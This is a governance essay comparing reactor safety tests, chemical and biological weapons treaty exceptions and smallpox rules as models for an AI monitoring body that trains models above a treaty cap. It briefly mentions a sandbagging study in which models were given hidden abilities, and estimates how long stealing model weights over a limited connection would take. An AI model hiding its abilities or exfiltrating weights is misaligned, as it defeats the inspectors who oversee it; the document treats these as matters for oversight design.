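LOFT was a pressurised water reactor, the most common commercial type, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. Reeder and Berta, in *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility*, give its heat output as 50 megawatts, about a sixtieth of a large power plant's. The designers reduced the volume of water in roughly the same proportion so that an accident would unfold about as fast as in a full-sized plant. They could not keep every proportion, and the core was less than half the usual height.

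EG&G Idaho, a private company, operated the reactor under a contract with the Department of Energy and reported the results to the NRC. The first large accident test with nuclear fuel took place in December 1978. In the second, in May 1979, the team simulated a complete break in one of the main pipes that carry water into the reactor:

1. The operators brought the reactor to conditions typical of a commercial plant.
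2. They opened fast-acting valves, and the water rushed out as a mixture of liquid and steam.
3. The nuclear reaction stopped, but the fuel rods heated up as they lost their cooling.
4. Within seconds some water surged back through the core and cooled the rods.
5. The emergency system refilled the reactor.

The fourth step was unexpected, and the rods reached only about 640°C, far below the legal limit of 1,200°C. In *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, Leach and Linebarger conclude that the early surge limited the temperature and would probably occur in a large commercial reactor too. The computer models had predicted higher temperatures than the team measured, so they were inaccurate, but in the safe direction.

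Other researchers suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the outside of the rods had helped cool them. The early surge also depended on how the pumps behaved. In a 1982 test, the team made the pumps slow down faster to prevent the surge, and the rods reached about 800°C. That was still well within the limit, and the emergency water reached the core, which it had not done in the small model of 1971.

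Before the second test, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania changed the programme. In March 1979 a reactor there partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had spent a decade worrying about large pipe breaks, but this was a small leak, so the LOFT team turned to small leaks and simulated the accident. In late 1980 they staged the same leak twice, once with the main pumps switched off early and once with them running. The reactor lost more water with the pumps running, which supported an instruction the NRC had already given operators to switch the pumps off early in such a leak.

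The programme later became partly international, and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries, oversaw a new series of tests, according to its *Loss-of-fluid Test (LOFT) Project* (2020). The facility ran 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985, according to INL's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility*. The last test, in July 1985, deliberately melted a bundle of fuel.

#### What the results did to the rules

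The emergency cooling rules were about five years old when LOFT ran its first test with nuclear fuel. In the meantime, regulators had made up for the missing data with pessimistic assumptions. For example, companies had to assume that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate.

LOFT and other experiments showed that the assumptions were stricter than necessary. In 1988 the NRC began to accept more realistic calculations, provided that companies also estimated the error in those calculations. This allowed some plants to run at higher power. A regulator with good data can therefore loosen a rule as well as tighten it, so companies under a training cap would have their own reason to want calibration runs.

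### Dependence on the developer's laboratories

The split corrected the fault that had delayed LOFT. The NRC had its own research budget, which nobody developing a breeder reactor could divert, and its commissioners made the final decisions on safety. LOFT ran its first nuclear test within four years of the split, after more than a decade of delays. The split was only part of the reason, because the hearings had already made emergency cooling a priority and much of the construction was already complete.

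Separating regulation from development did not fully change regulators' attitudes. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found in 1979 that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional outlook survived at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This is unsurprising, since most of the new agency's staff came from the old one. An AI monitoring body that hired mainly from AI companies could have the same problem, no matter how carefully the law separated it from them.

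The NRC also continued to buy much of its research from laboratories that worked for the Department of Energy. A laboratory that helps to design a reactor may be reluctant to criticise it, and its managers may hesitate to embarrass the department that provides most of their funding. The NRC could reduce this danger by specifying the tests itself and having its own staff analyse the data. It could not easily hire other laboratories instead, because nobody else in the country had a reactor like LOFT.

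In 1978, Congress required anyone seeking a research or advisory contract with the NRC to disclose interests that might bias the work. Before signing, the NRC has to find that a conflict of interest is unlikely or that conditions in the contract avoid it. If it can find neither, it may sign only when doing so is in the national interest and the contract includes conditions to limit the harm.

In 2005 Congress relaxed this rule for the Department of Energy and the operators of its facilities. The NRC may now hire them even when it cannot reduce a conflict of interest at all, as long as it has adequate justification. Congress presumably made the exception because the NRC has few alternatives. As a result, the rule is weakest for the laboratories the NRC depends on most. If only a few companies and government laboratories could carry out a large training run, an AI monitoring body would probably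 need a similar exception.

### The regulator in 2025 and 2026

The separation has become less clear since President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. The order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. That brings back part of the AEC's double role, though the NRC still does not build reactors. The following month Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

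In June 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the agency's autonomy but argued that soaring demand for electricity requires regulators to license reactors faster (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The next month the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) wrote that it might be the most consequential in a generation.

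On 22 October 2026, the NRC completed a narrower rule that bears more directly on the split. The Department of Energy and the Department of War (the Defense Department's name since 2025) can authorise demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. Under the new rule, a company that wants to sell such a design can cite the earlier authorisation as evidence that its safety features work. The NRC explains that the executive order is meant to limit its review to the risks that commercial use would add, leaving out those the departments have already addressed.

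A good argument for this is that repeating a sound test wastes time and money. The AEC's regulators also used data from government reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that applicants must still meet all the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC clarified some of these duties after receiving 136 comments on its proposal.

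But the NRC had much more control over the evidence from LOFT. It paid for those experiments and chose them to answer its own questions, whereas a demonstration programme exists mainly to get new reactors working. The department that runs the programme also decides whether each reactor is safe enough to operate. The NRC's staff can ask for more evidence or commission their own research, but they may need that department's laboratories to do it. The rule was due to take effect in late November, so the NRC has had almost no time to show how it will treat an authorisation that its own experts doubt.

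## Defensive research under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Almost every government has promised never to possess chemical or biological weapons, but the treaties let governments handle dangerous chemicals and germs for defense. An army needs nerve agent to test its gas masks, and a vaccine laboratory needs the germ it is trying to protect people from. This combination of a ban and a defensive exception makes the treaties a closer match for a ban on AI training than the rules for nuclear power, which governments license and promote. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the weight of the most dangerous chemicals a government may hold for defensive work and requires inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention leaves each government to judge its own defensive work.

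### One tonne per country

The chemical treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they obey it. The tightest rules cover Schedule 1, a list of chemicals, such as nerve agents, that have very few peaceful uses. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to make or hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The amounts must be no larger than those purposes justify. A state may never hold more than one tonne in total, or acquire more than one tonne in any year.

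The one-tonne ceiling makes the exception much easier to police. Governments could argue for years about whether a defence programme needs 300 kilograms, but inspectors with access can check the limit by weighing a country's holdings.

A tonne is tiny compared with a military arsenal. The OPCW (2025) reports that eight states destroyed about 70,494 tonnes of their most dangerous declared weapons under its supervision. If all 193 members held their full tonne, the total would be less than 0.3% of that. The 70,494 tonnes include 2.9 tonnes that governments withdrew from their weapon stocks for permitted purposes instead of destroying. The ceiling rules out an arsenal, but a tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people.

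The treaty also limits where a state can make the chemicals.

| Place | Yearly limit | Purposes | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" | Within the national tonne | All four | Yes |
| One other site for defence work | 10 kg | Protection | Yes |
| Other approved sites | 10 kg each | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Under 100 g each | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | No |

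A medical laboratory can therefore make 50 grams without telling the OPCW, but a defence laboratory cannot. At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the larger vessels may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production line may not be set up to run continuously. These limits guard against breakout, because a plant that works in small batches would take a long time to produce enough for an arsenal.

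### Notice and inspection

A state can approve its own facilities for defensive research without the OPCW's permission, but it must tell the OPCW what they will do and let inspectors in. It must describe any new small-scale facility, with diagrams and a list of equipment, at least 180 days before work begins, and agree on inspection procedures before the facility opens. Every year it reports what the facility made, used and stored. It also declares its plans for the coming year at least 90 days before that year starts, including how much of each chemical it expects to make and why.

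At the small-scale facility, inspectors mainly check that the declared quantities are right and that the total stays under a tonne. At the 10-kilogram sites, they also check that the amounts fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted any of the chemicals. The treaty ties the frequency of visits to the risk and sets no fixed number.

The OPCW inspects Schedule 1 facilities much more often than ordinary chemical plants. At the end of 2024 there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states. Inspectors had visited 11 of them (39%) during the year, compared with about 3% of the ordinary plants open to inspection. A Schedule 1 inspection also took longer, averaging about 21 inspector-days against eight for an ordinary plant.

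Britain's small-scale facility is at Porton Down, a military research site in Wiltshire. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records Schedule 1 inspections in Britain in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Britain also reports to the OPCW each year on its programme for defending against chemical weapons.

Of the 24 states with declared facilities, 21 submitted their plans for 2026 by the October deadline, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). The 21 included the United States, China, Iran, India and Pakistan.

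A state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member state, which may not pass them on, and both must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead. Seventeen states declared 29 transfers for 2023. Both the sender and the receiver reported 28 of them, so the OPCW could compare their accounts. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that governments loosened the notice rule in 1999 so that laboratories could send a few milligrams of one toxin for medical tests without the 30-day wait.

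### How the inspectors' laboratories prove their skill

The OPCW needs people who can recognise banned chemicals, but it leaves much of that work to national laboratories. Although it has its own laboratory at its Centre for Chemistry and Technology, near The Hague, it normally sends samples from suspected attacks to "designated" laboratories for analysis. Member states run these laboratories, and the OPCW tests them.

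In 2024, for example, Ukraine asked for help after an incident near the front line. An OPCW team collected a grenade shell and two soil samples that Ukraine had gathered. The OPCW's laboratory prepared them and sent them to two designated laboratories, which separately identified a riot control agent. The OPCW says in *Designated Laboratories* that it doesn't reveal which laboratories work on a case.

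To qualify for soil, water and similar samples, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and three A grades, or two As and a B, in three consecutive OPCW tests. It must normally take a test every year to stay qualified. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of these laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, four of them suspended. A suspended laboratory can't receive real samples.

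The tests are demanding. In the round that ended in March, the OPCW (2026) had participants look for seven chemicals in prepared samples. Twelve of the 25 laboratories taking the ordinary test got an A. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but got the lowest grade because it did not supply enough data to prove any of them. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped mark the results, so the OPCW did not have to do all the work itself. Russian, Chinese, Iranian, British and American laboratories all got As.

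An AI monitoring body could similarly test the national teams that help it. It could plant hidden abilities in some models, as the British researchers did in their sandbagging study, and see which teams find them. A government that disputed a finding would then know that its own experts had passed the same test as its rival's.

#### Reference data and reference chemicals

Analysts identify a chemical by comparing its measurements with those of a known sample. The OPCW keeps a shared library of such measurements, which by the end of 2024 included mass spectrometry data, used to identify molecules by weight, for 4,711 chemicals. Inspectors can take the data to a site without carrying the chemicals. Member states nominate the experts who check new entries, and these experts need not work for a designated laboratory. OPCW (2026) lists participants from the United States, India and South Korea,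 with a Chinese observer.

An AI monitoring body could similarly use a library of labelled power readings. National laboratories could run the sample training jobs and share the recordings, so inspectors would need to train only the classifier.

Laboratories still need small amounts of the real chemicals to calibrate instruments and practise. They can make these chemicals under their own government's authority or obtain them from another member state. Many designated laboratories belong to defence ministries, and some, including those at Porton Down and the Dutch institute TNO, share a site with a Schedule 1 facility. Overheid.nl's *Facility Agreement* covers OPCW inspections of TNO's defensive work. The OPCW therefore inspects some of the organisations whose analysis it relies on.

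### Whose law covers the samples

A designated laboratory's chemicals count towards its country's one-tonne limit, and national law determines who may handle them. In 2025 Britain licensed 11 organisations to handle Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine, pharmaceuticals or research, two of which were also allowed to make them. A Dutch decree requires exemption holders to describe a new facility to the minister seven months before it opens, which leaves the government about a month to meet the treaty's 180-day deadline.

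The treaty is less clear about whether the OPCW's own laboratory may hold Schedule 1 chemicals. The Schedule 1 rules address only "a State Party", which the OPCW is not. They let states transfer the chemicals only to other states, and they don't list verification among the four permitted purposes. Other parts of the treaty allow inspectors to take samples and have them analysed elsewhere, but those provisions don't clearly cover a permanent stock of reference chemicals. MIRI's draft AI treaty has the same gap, since it binds states and doesn't specify what their technical body may do.

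The OPCW and the Netherlands dealt with many of the practical problems in a separate agreement. In the text that member states approved, the OPCW (1997) has these protections:

- Nobody may search or seize the OPCW's property, and its samples are inviolable wherever they are.
- Inside its headquarters, which include its laboratories, OPCW regulations override Dutch laws that conflict with them. If the two sides disagree, the OPCW's rule applies until arbitrators decide.
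- Dutch import and export bans don't apply to articles the OPCW needs for official work.
- The Netherlands isn't responsible for what the OPCW does merely because the headquarters are on Dutch soil.

The last of these would solve much of Switzerland's problem in the earlier example, where the host country had promised to permit no large training runs on its territory. Under the agreement, people can still sue the OPCW over deaths and injuries it causes in the Netherlands, and inspectors must follow Dutch rules when they transport toxic chemicals. But the agreement doesn't specify whether Schedule 1 chemicals in the OPCW's laboratory count towards the Netherlands' one-tonne limit, or who has to declare them. Governments can tolerate that uncertainty over a few grams of chemicals, but they would be less comfortable with it over a model trained above the cap.

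### The biological exception

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Article I forbids members from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A prophylactic purpose is one that prevents disease, for example with vaccines.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit. A limit on quantity would be less useful for germs, because a small sample can be grown into a large stock. The treaty also names no permitted facilities and creates no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

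Since the late 1980s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange yearly reports, which now cover their biological defence programmes. Many states have failed to send them, and nobody checks the ones that arrive. A small support office in Geneva collects the reports but has no power to inspect.

The Soviet Union exploited the Biological Weapons Convention's allowance for peaceful work, and its lack of inspectors, almost from the beginning. It was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet after signing it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Inspectors might not have uncovered all of it, but without inspections the Soviet government needed only a plausible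 peaceful explanation.

### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in the *New York Times* that the United States had been doing secret defensive research that came close to the treaty's limits. They described three projects:

| Project | Agency | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | Building and testing a model of a Soviet germ bomb |
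| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Building a small germ plant from equipment on open sale, to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | A plan to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported, to test the American vaccine |

The Bacchus project's plant made only harmless germs. The United States left both Bacchus and Clear Vision out of its yearly reports to other treaty members.

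The government said all this work was defensive and therefore legal. Its case was strongest for the vaccine test. The treaty allows members to keep dangerous germs for protection, and a vaccine maker can't be sure a vaccine works against a new strain without testing it on that strain. The Bacchus project was also easy to defend, because the treaty doesn't ban fermenters and the team never made a dangerous germ.

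The model bomb was harder to justify, and officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about it. The exception for protective purposes appears in the paragraph on germs and toxins, while a separate paragraph bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for defence. Critics argued that a copy of a bomb has a hostile design regardless of why it was made. Defenders replied that the Americans had designed their model for testing, not for attack, and that it lacked parts a working bomb would need.

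The critics' reading of the treaty is better, at least for a complete weapon. If a defensive motive were enough, the second paragraph would add very little to the first, and any country could build bombs to study them. But a partial model that can't work as a weapon may not count as the "equipment" the treaty forbids. The treaty didn't assign anyone to decide, so American lawyers judged their own country's projects in secret.

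Washington would hardly have accepted the same explanation from Moscow or Tehran. This objection is more political than legal, but it matters for an AI treaty. Government inspectors might train a model above the cap to learn what violators can do, and honestly describe the run as defensive. A rival government that learned of the run from a newspaper would have little reason to believe them.

#### The end of the verification protocol

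When the article appeared, negotiators had just lost their best chance of fixing the treaty. Since 1995 they had been working on a protocol that would have created an inspecting organisation, required members to declare their main defensive programmes and allowed visits to declared sites. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biological defence work and companies' trade secrets. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their conference without agreement.

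The disclosures came six weeks after the rejection, so they can't have caused it, but the secret projects themselves may have contributed. Officials told the *Times* that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for turning down the draft. The exception had given the government something to hide, and so a reason to oppose inspection. An AI body that started large secret runs before anyone had agreed how to inspect them could create the same incentive.

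The official objections had some merit, because many ordinary laboratories can do the forbidden work and a cheat could remove the evidence quickly. Inspections also would not have dealt with every danger from defensive research. Within weeks of the article, somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, although a National Research Council panel said in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish this. International inspectors who count declared stocks would be unlikely to notice the theft of such a small amount.

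The Department of Homeland Security later set up a group of senior officials to check that its biological defence projects comply with the treaty. This is better than leaving the question to the scientists involved, but the group belongs to the department whose work it reviews.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention resumed discussing verification in a working group they created in 2022, but had not reached an agreement by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Its developers will have to train it to recognise weapons work. Other governments would also have to trust a model from a country that has its own defensive programme to protect, much as rivals under a training ban would have to trust an investigator on loan.

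### Smallpox and approval from outside

Biological research does need outside approval if it uses the smallpox virus. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples of the virus or gave them up, until only two collections were officially left. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is now at Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia that once worked for the Soviet weapons programme.

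The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, planned to have both collections destroyed in 1999. It then allowed the two laboratories to keep them temporarily for research on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. An international advisory committee reviews proposals to use the live virus, and WHO decides whether to approve them. The laboratories report their results to the committee, and WHO teams regularly inspect their safety and security. Other laboratories may hold no more than 20% of the virus's DNA, and only with WHO's permission.

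These rules require more of laboratories than the chemical treaty does. A chemical defence laboratory has to tell the OPCW its plans, but a smallpox laboratory has to convince outsiders that a project is worth doing. The rules also give the United States and Russia equal privileges, so neither has to rely on the other's laboratory. Countries without a collection have a say through the committee and the Assembly.

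The temporary permission has now lasted 27 years. The Assembly first extended it until 2002 at the latest, then dropped the fixed date. Each extension had a reason, usually that researchers had not finished developing a drug or vaccine. Deletion of the weights from a calibration run could be delayed in the same way, with researchers repeatedly asking to do one more test first.

The approval system also depends heavily on cooperation, because WHO cannot force the laboratories in Atlanta and Siberia to comply. The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal, so the Atlanta collection is now in a country outside the organisation that oversees it. The Biological Weapons Convention still prohibits the CDC from making weapons, but whether American scientists keep submitting their projects for approval now depends much more on the US government's willingness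 to cooperate.

The system also cannot guarantee that only two collections of smallpox exist. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a government storeroom near Washington. The CDC later destroyed them with WHO observers present.

### What the comparison says about suspicion

An uninspected exception leaves room for suspicion. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, but only China voted with it, while three members voted against and ten abstained. The accusation was poorly supported, but no inspectorate had years of records from the laboratories with which to answer it.

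Inspecting the defensive research that a treaty permits doesn't stop accusations either. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018. Russian officials suggested that the nerve agent might have come from Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, only a few miles away. Porton Down's inspection record could not disprove this, because an assassin needs too little nerve agent for inspectors to notice it missing from a national stock.

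The OPCW could still help other governments judge the case. It collected its own samples, and designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found something else. The OPCW explained that it had put the other substance into a control sample to check the laboratory's work. Russia kept its position, but countries without their own evidence no longer had to choose between the British and Russian accounts of what the chemical was.

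Inspecting declared sites also does little about undeclared ones. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, but its former government never fully accounted for its programme. After that government fell, OPCW teams visited more sites, and at least two may be places Syria should have declared, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). By the time of that meeting, fighting in the region had put further visits on hold.

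The treaty allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice. No government had requested one in the treaty's first 27 years. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, adds that the OPCW depends on its members and the Security Council for enforcement. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Council blocked stronger measures. Wasil concludes that an AI inspectorate could provide valuable evidence but would need powerful governments to act on it.

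The comparison supports the fairly narrow claim that governments have better grounds for trusting another state's defensive work when that state declares it and inspectors can check it than when they have only a promise. It doesn't prove that inspection reduces suspicion overall, because the treaties differ in other ways. The biological treaty has no inspectors for any of its rules, including the defensive exception. Governments wrote it in the middle of the Cold War, but finished the chemical treaty just after the Cold War, when Moscow and Washington were both ready to destroy their stocks. Chemical plants are also easier to inspect than biological ones. With only two treaties to compare, nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from the one-tonne rule.

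Toxins might eventually offer a better comparison, because both treaties cover them. The chemical inspectors are already building their expertise in toxins. In early 2026, the OPCW discussed the results of its second trial test for biological toxins, in which 28 laboratories took part (OPCW, 2026).

### A capped exception for training

The chemical model would suit a training ban well in one respect, because large training runs need a lot of hardware, which inspectors can count. A treaty could allow the monitoring body one declared cluster and a yearly FLOP allowance, and require it to submit its plans 90 days before each year begins.

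If the body had 3,000 H100s and could use 10²⁵ FLOP a year on runs above the cap, it could make three calibration runs a year at three times the cap, each taking about a month. A run the size of Grok 4's would take the same cluster more than 13 years at 40% of full speed. The limit on chips would work like the limit on reaction vessels, because the body could not secretly use its exemption to train frontier models without getting many more chips. Inspectors from rival states could check the cluster, just as the OPCW checks national defence laboratories.

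An allowance of this kind suits trained models less well. Testing a nerve agent uses it up, but a model's weights remain after every test and are easy to copy, which makes them more like germs. A FLOP allowance would limit how many dangerous models the body makes but would not contain them afterwards. The smallpox rules, which authorise very few sites and require outside approval for each project, are a better guide to containment.

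The chemical treaty also avoids disputes over privilege by giving every member the same exception, which most don't use. This works because a tonne of nerve agent gives no country a decisive advantage. But a ban on AI training would fail if 193 governments could each train one model above the cap. An AI treaty would have to limit the exception to one or two sites, as with smallpox, and persuade countries without a site to accept the arrangement.

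## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and what rules they suggest

Governments have used several arrangements besides the smallpox rules, and drafters have proposed more. In the table, "the restricted work" means training above the cap or building a banned system in the AI cases, and making or handling the dangerous material in the other cases.

| Case | Who may do the restricted work | Who authorises it | Ceiling | Declared? | Who inspects it | Enforcer separate from doer? |
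|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Anyone with a carve-out, perhaps including the CTB | The CTB; the US or China can veto | None above the cap | Yes, to the CTB | American and Chinese inspectors | Not if the CTB trains |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (sponsors' summary) | Perhaps the department that enforces it | Nobody named | None | No rule | Nobody named | No |
| British testing of image generators | Authorised testers, once regulations exist | A minister | None in the Act | To the minister | Left to the regulations | Not if the minister authorises government staff |
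| American atomic plan, 1946 | The international authority | The authority | None | Not settled | A UN body would supervise | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five countries | The treaty itself | None | Not under this treaty | Nobody inspects their weapons | Yes |
| American reactor safety tests | A government reactor | Department of Energy | None in law | Results went to the NRC | The department's own safety officials | Yes |
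| Chemical weapons treaty | Any member, for four purposes | Its own government | One tonne per country | Yes | The OPCW | Yes |
| Biological weapons treaty | Any member, for peaceful purposes | Its own government | No fixed amount | Yearly reports, often missing | Nobody | There is no enforcing body |
| Smallpox research | Two laboratories | WHO, project by project | Two sites | Yes | WHO | Yes |

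The established inspectorates leave most of the dangerous work to others. The IAEA borrows weapons experts, the NRC commissioned others to stage reactor accidents, the OPCW sends samples to national laboratories, and WHO reviews experiments that it does not perform. The 1946 plan for an atomic authority was the clearest proposal for an enforcer to do the forbidden work itself, and it was never carried out. This pattern is only weak evidence that keeping enforcement separate from the dangerous work is better, since governments may have refused to give dangerous tools to an organisation they did not control.

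The cases differ most in how much outsiders can find out. Only the chemical and smallpox rules combine a firm limit with declarations and outside inspectors.

### Six solutions and what they cost

Drafters can leave out any rule for the monitoring body itself, as the chemical treaty does for the OPCW's own laboratory. That is easy to negotiate, but it would be dangerous in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without the CTB's explicit authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Article XII allows members to sabotage or destroy the hardware as a last resort. A government that believed the CTB had no power to authorise its own run could claim a right to attack the CTB's data centre.

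A blanket exemption frees the overseer from the ban for anything it does in its official role. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* comes close to this for Britain's intelligence agencies. An officer charged with possessing an illegal image generator has a defence if possessing it served any of the agency's functions. The agency avoids delay and keeps its secrets, but outsiders cannot tell whether its staff abuse the exemption. A monitoring body with an exemption this wide could lawfully train a model the size of Grok 4, not just a small classifier.

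The same section gives Ofcom a narrower statutory defence, which covers only its online safety work but extends to people who assist it. Anyone charged has to prove that they acted for that purpose. This works in a country with police and courts. An international body would normally have immunity, so no court would test its defence, though the defence would still protect its contractors. To restrain the body itself, its permission to train models needs to carry penalties that don't depend on a trial, such as losing access to its chips.

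When an exception is capped, inspectors can catch abuse by comparing the measured quantity with the cap. The exempt party has to spend time on inspections and give up some secrecy. It may also come to treat the cap as an entitlement, because a yearly allowance gives it a reason to use the full amount before the next budget.

Giving the work to an outside laboratory lets the inspectors judge the results without having to defend the decision to train. But under a cap that binds everyone, that laboratory still needs an exception, and it will be in a particular country. The inspectors also come to depend on the outside laboratory, as the NRC did.

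Giving the monitoring body a monopoly on training makes clear who may train, and the monitor need never fall behind the people it polices. But it leaves nobody else able to check the monitor. A monopoly also requires every government to give up its own work, and in the 1946 talks on atomic energy, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should do so first.

### One calibration run under each solution

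Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and the monitoring body asks for a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy 3,000 H100s for about a month.

| Solution | Before the run | During the run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The body's lawyers decide that the treaty allows it | Nobody outside has to know | The body keeps the weights; other governments may dispute the run if they learn of it |
| Blanket exemption | Managers record that the run serves an official function | The body supervises itself | The body has no duty to delete the weights |
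| Statutory defence | A minister or council names the team, the purpose and the conditions | The team keeps records to prove that it obeyed | Anyone who broke the conditions loses the defence; the conditions must cover the weights |
| Capped and inspected exception | The body declares its plan and has enough of its yearly allowance left | Inspectors from rival states measure the computing | The body deducts the run from its allowance; the weights need a separate rule |
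| Another institution | The body designs the experiment and an exempt laboratory agrees to do it | The laboratory trains while the body's staff watch | The laboratory holds the weights; the body gets the results and checks the deletion |
| Monopoly | The authority's own board approves | The authority's staff train and supervise | The weights join the authority's stock, ready for its next model |

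No single solution is enough. Silence and a blanket exemption leave the weights to the body's discretion, and a ceiling on FLOP counts training runs but not copies. A workable permission would combine the chemical treaty's ceiling, WHO's project-by-project approval and the NRC's distance from the people running the experiment. It could work like this:

1. **The body states the question.** It explains why declared runs and existing models cannot answer it, and which test results would lead it to recommend a lower cap.
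2. **It files what a developer would file.** Scher and colleagues require developers to report all their code and data, an estimate of the FLOP, and any small changes they may want to make during training. The body should do the same.
3. **Outsiders vote.** The council approves this one run, on the advice of experts who do not work for the body.
4. **A separate team trains the model.** Its members have no part in enforcement, and inspectors from rival states watch the chips.
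5. **The team stops at the ordinary cap.** The cluster does about 10²³ FLOP a day, so it reaches 10²⁴ on the tenth day. The team tests the model, and the council decides whether to continue.
6. **The run ends at its limit.** Inspectors can order a pause earlier if the model shows worrying abilities, as the draft treaty allows the CTB to do with developers' runs.
7. **The weights stay at the site until a fixed date.** Testers come to the model. After 90 days the team destroys the weights unless the council votes to keep them.

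The test on the tenth day would tend to understate the danger. A partly trained model usually performs worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point, and the team would not have done any post-training yet. The test would still give the council a chance to stop the run before the model exceeded what the treaty allows everyone else to build.

Inspectors should also see the smaller training runs at an exempt cluster. According to UK government guidance (2016), any declared facility that produces the most dangerous scheduled chemicals is open to inspection, but plants handling less dangerous ones can be inspected only above a threshold. The stricter rule should apply to an exempt cluster, because staff could otherwise split a large run into many small ones to avoid inspection.

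The deletion date matters because governments are bad at ending arrangements they have set up. None of the treaties Finke surveyed includes conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse, and the temporary permission to keep smallpox has lasted 27 years. If deletion happens by default, anyone who wants one more test has to win a council vote each time.

Keeping the weights in the building until then mainly requires controlling what leaves it. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to remove storage devices from a training site, and in this building the rule should cover everybody. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A thief would need about 185 days to send it all through a connection limited to 100 kilobits a second, which is enough for written test results. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would cut that to 46 days, so the limit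 gives guards time to notice a theft but does not make it impossible.

The choice of data centre could also help. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "mutually verified" data centre that can process secret material without revealing it, using hardware and code that both sides have checked. They think this kind of verification could be working within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They also judge that projects in which states pool resources can already be verified, because members can see what their joint institution does. Rules on what happens inside each country's data centres, in their view, cannot be verified today. A calibration run with staff from several countries might therefore be easier to check than the ban it is meant to support.

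The treaty should fix the ceiling, the vote and the deletion rule, and leave the technical conditions to an annex. The UK government made a similar choice for its testing defence, because AI changes quickly and ministers may need to revise authorisations at short notice. This approach risks delay. Parliament has approved the principle of the defence, but testers are still waiting for the regulations.

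### Appearances

A training run by the monitoring body has to look acceptable as well as be safe. Finke assumes that members of an AI agreement could not switch off one another's chips, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If people already think that the inspectors cheat, a government caught breaking the agreement does less damage to its reputation.

#### Hypocrisy

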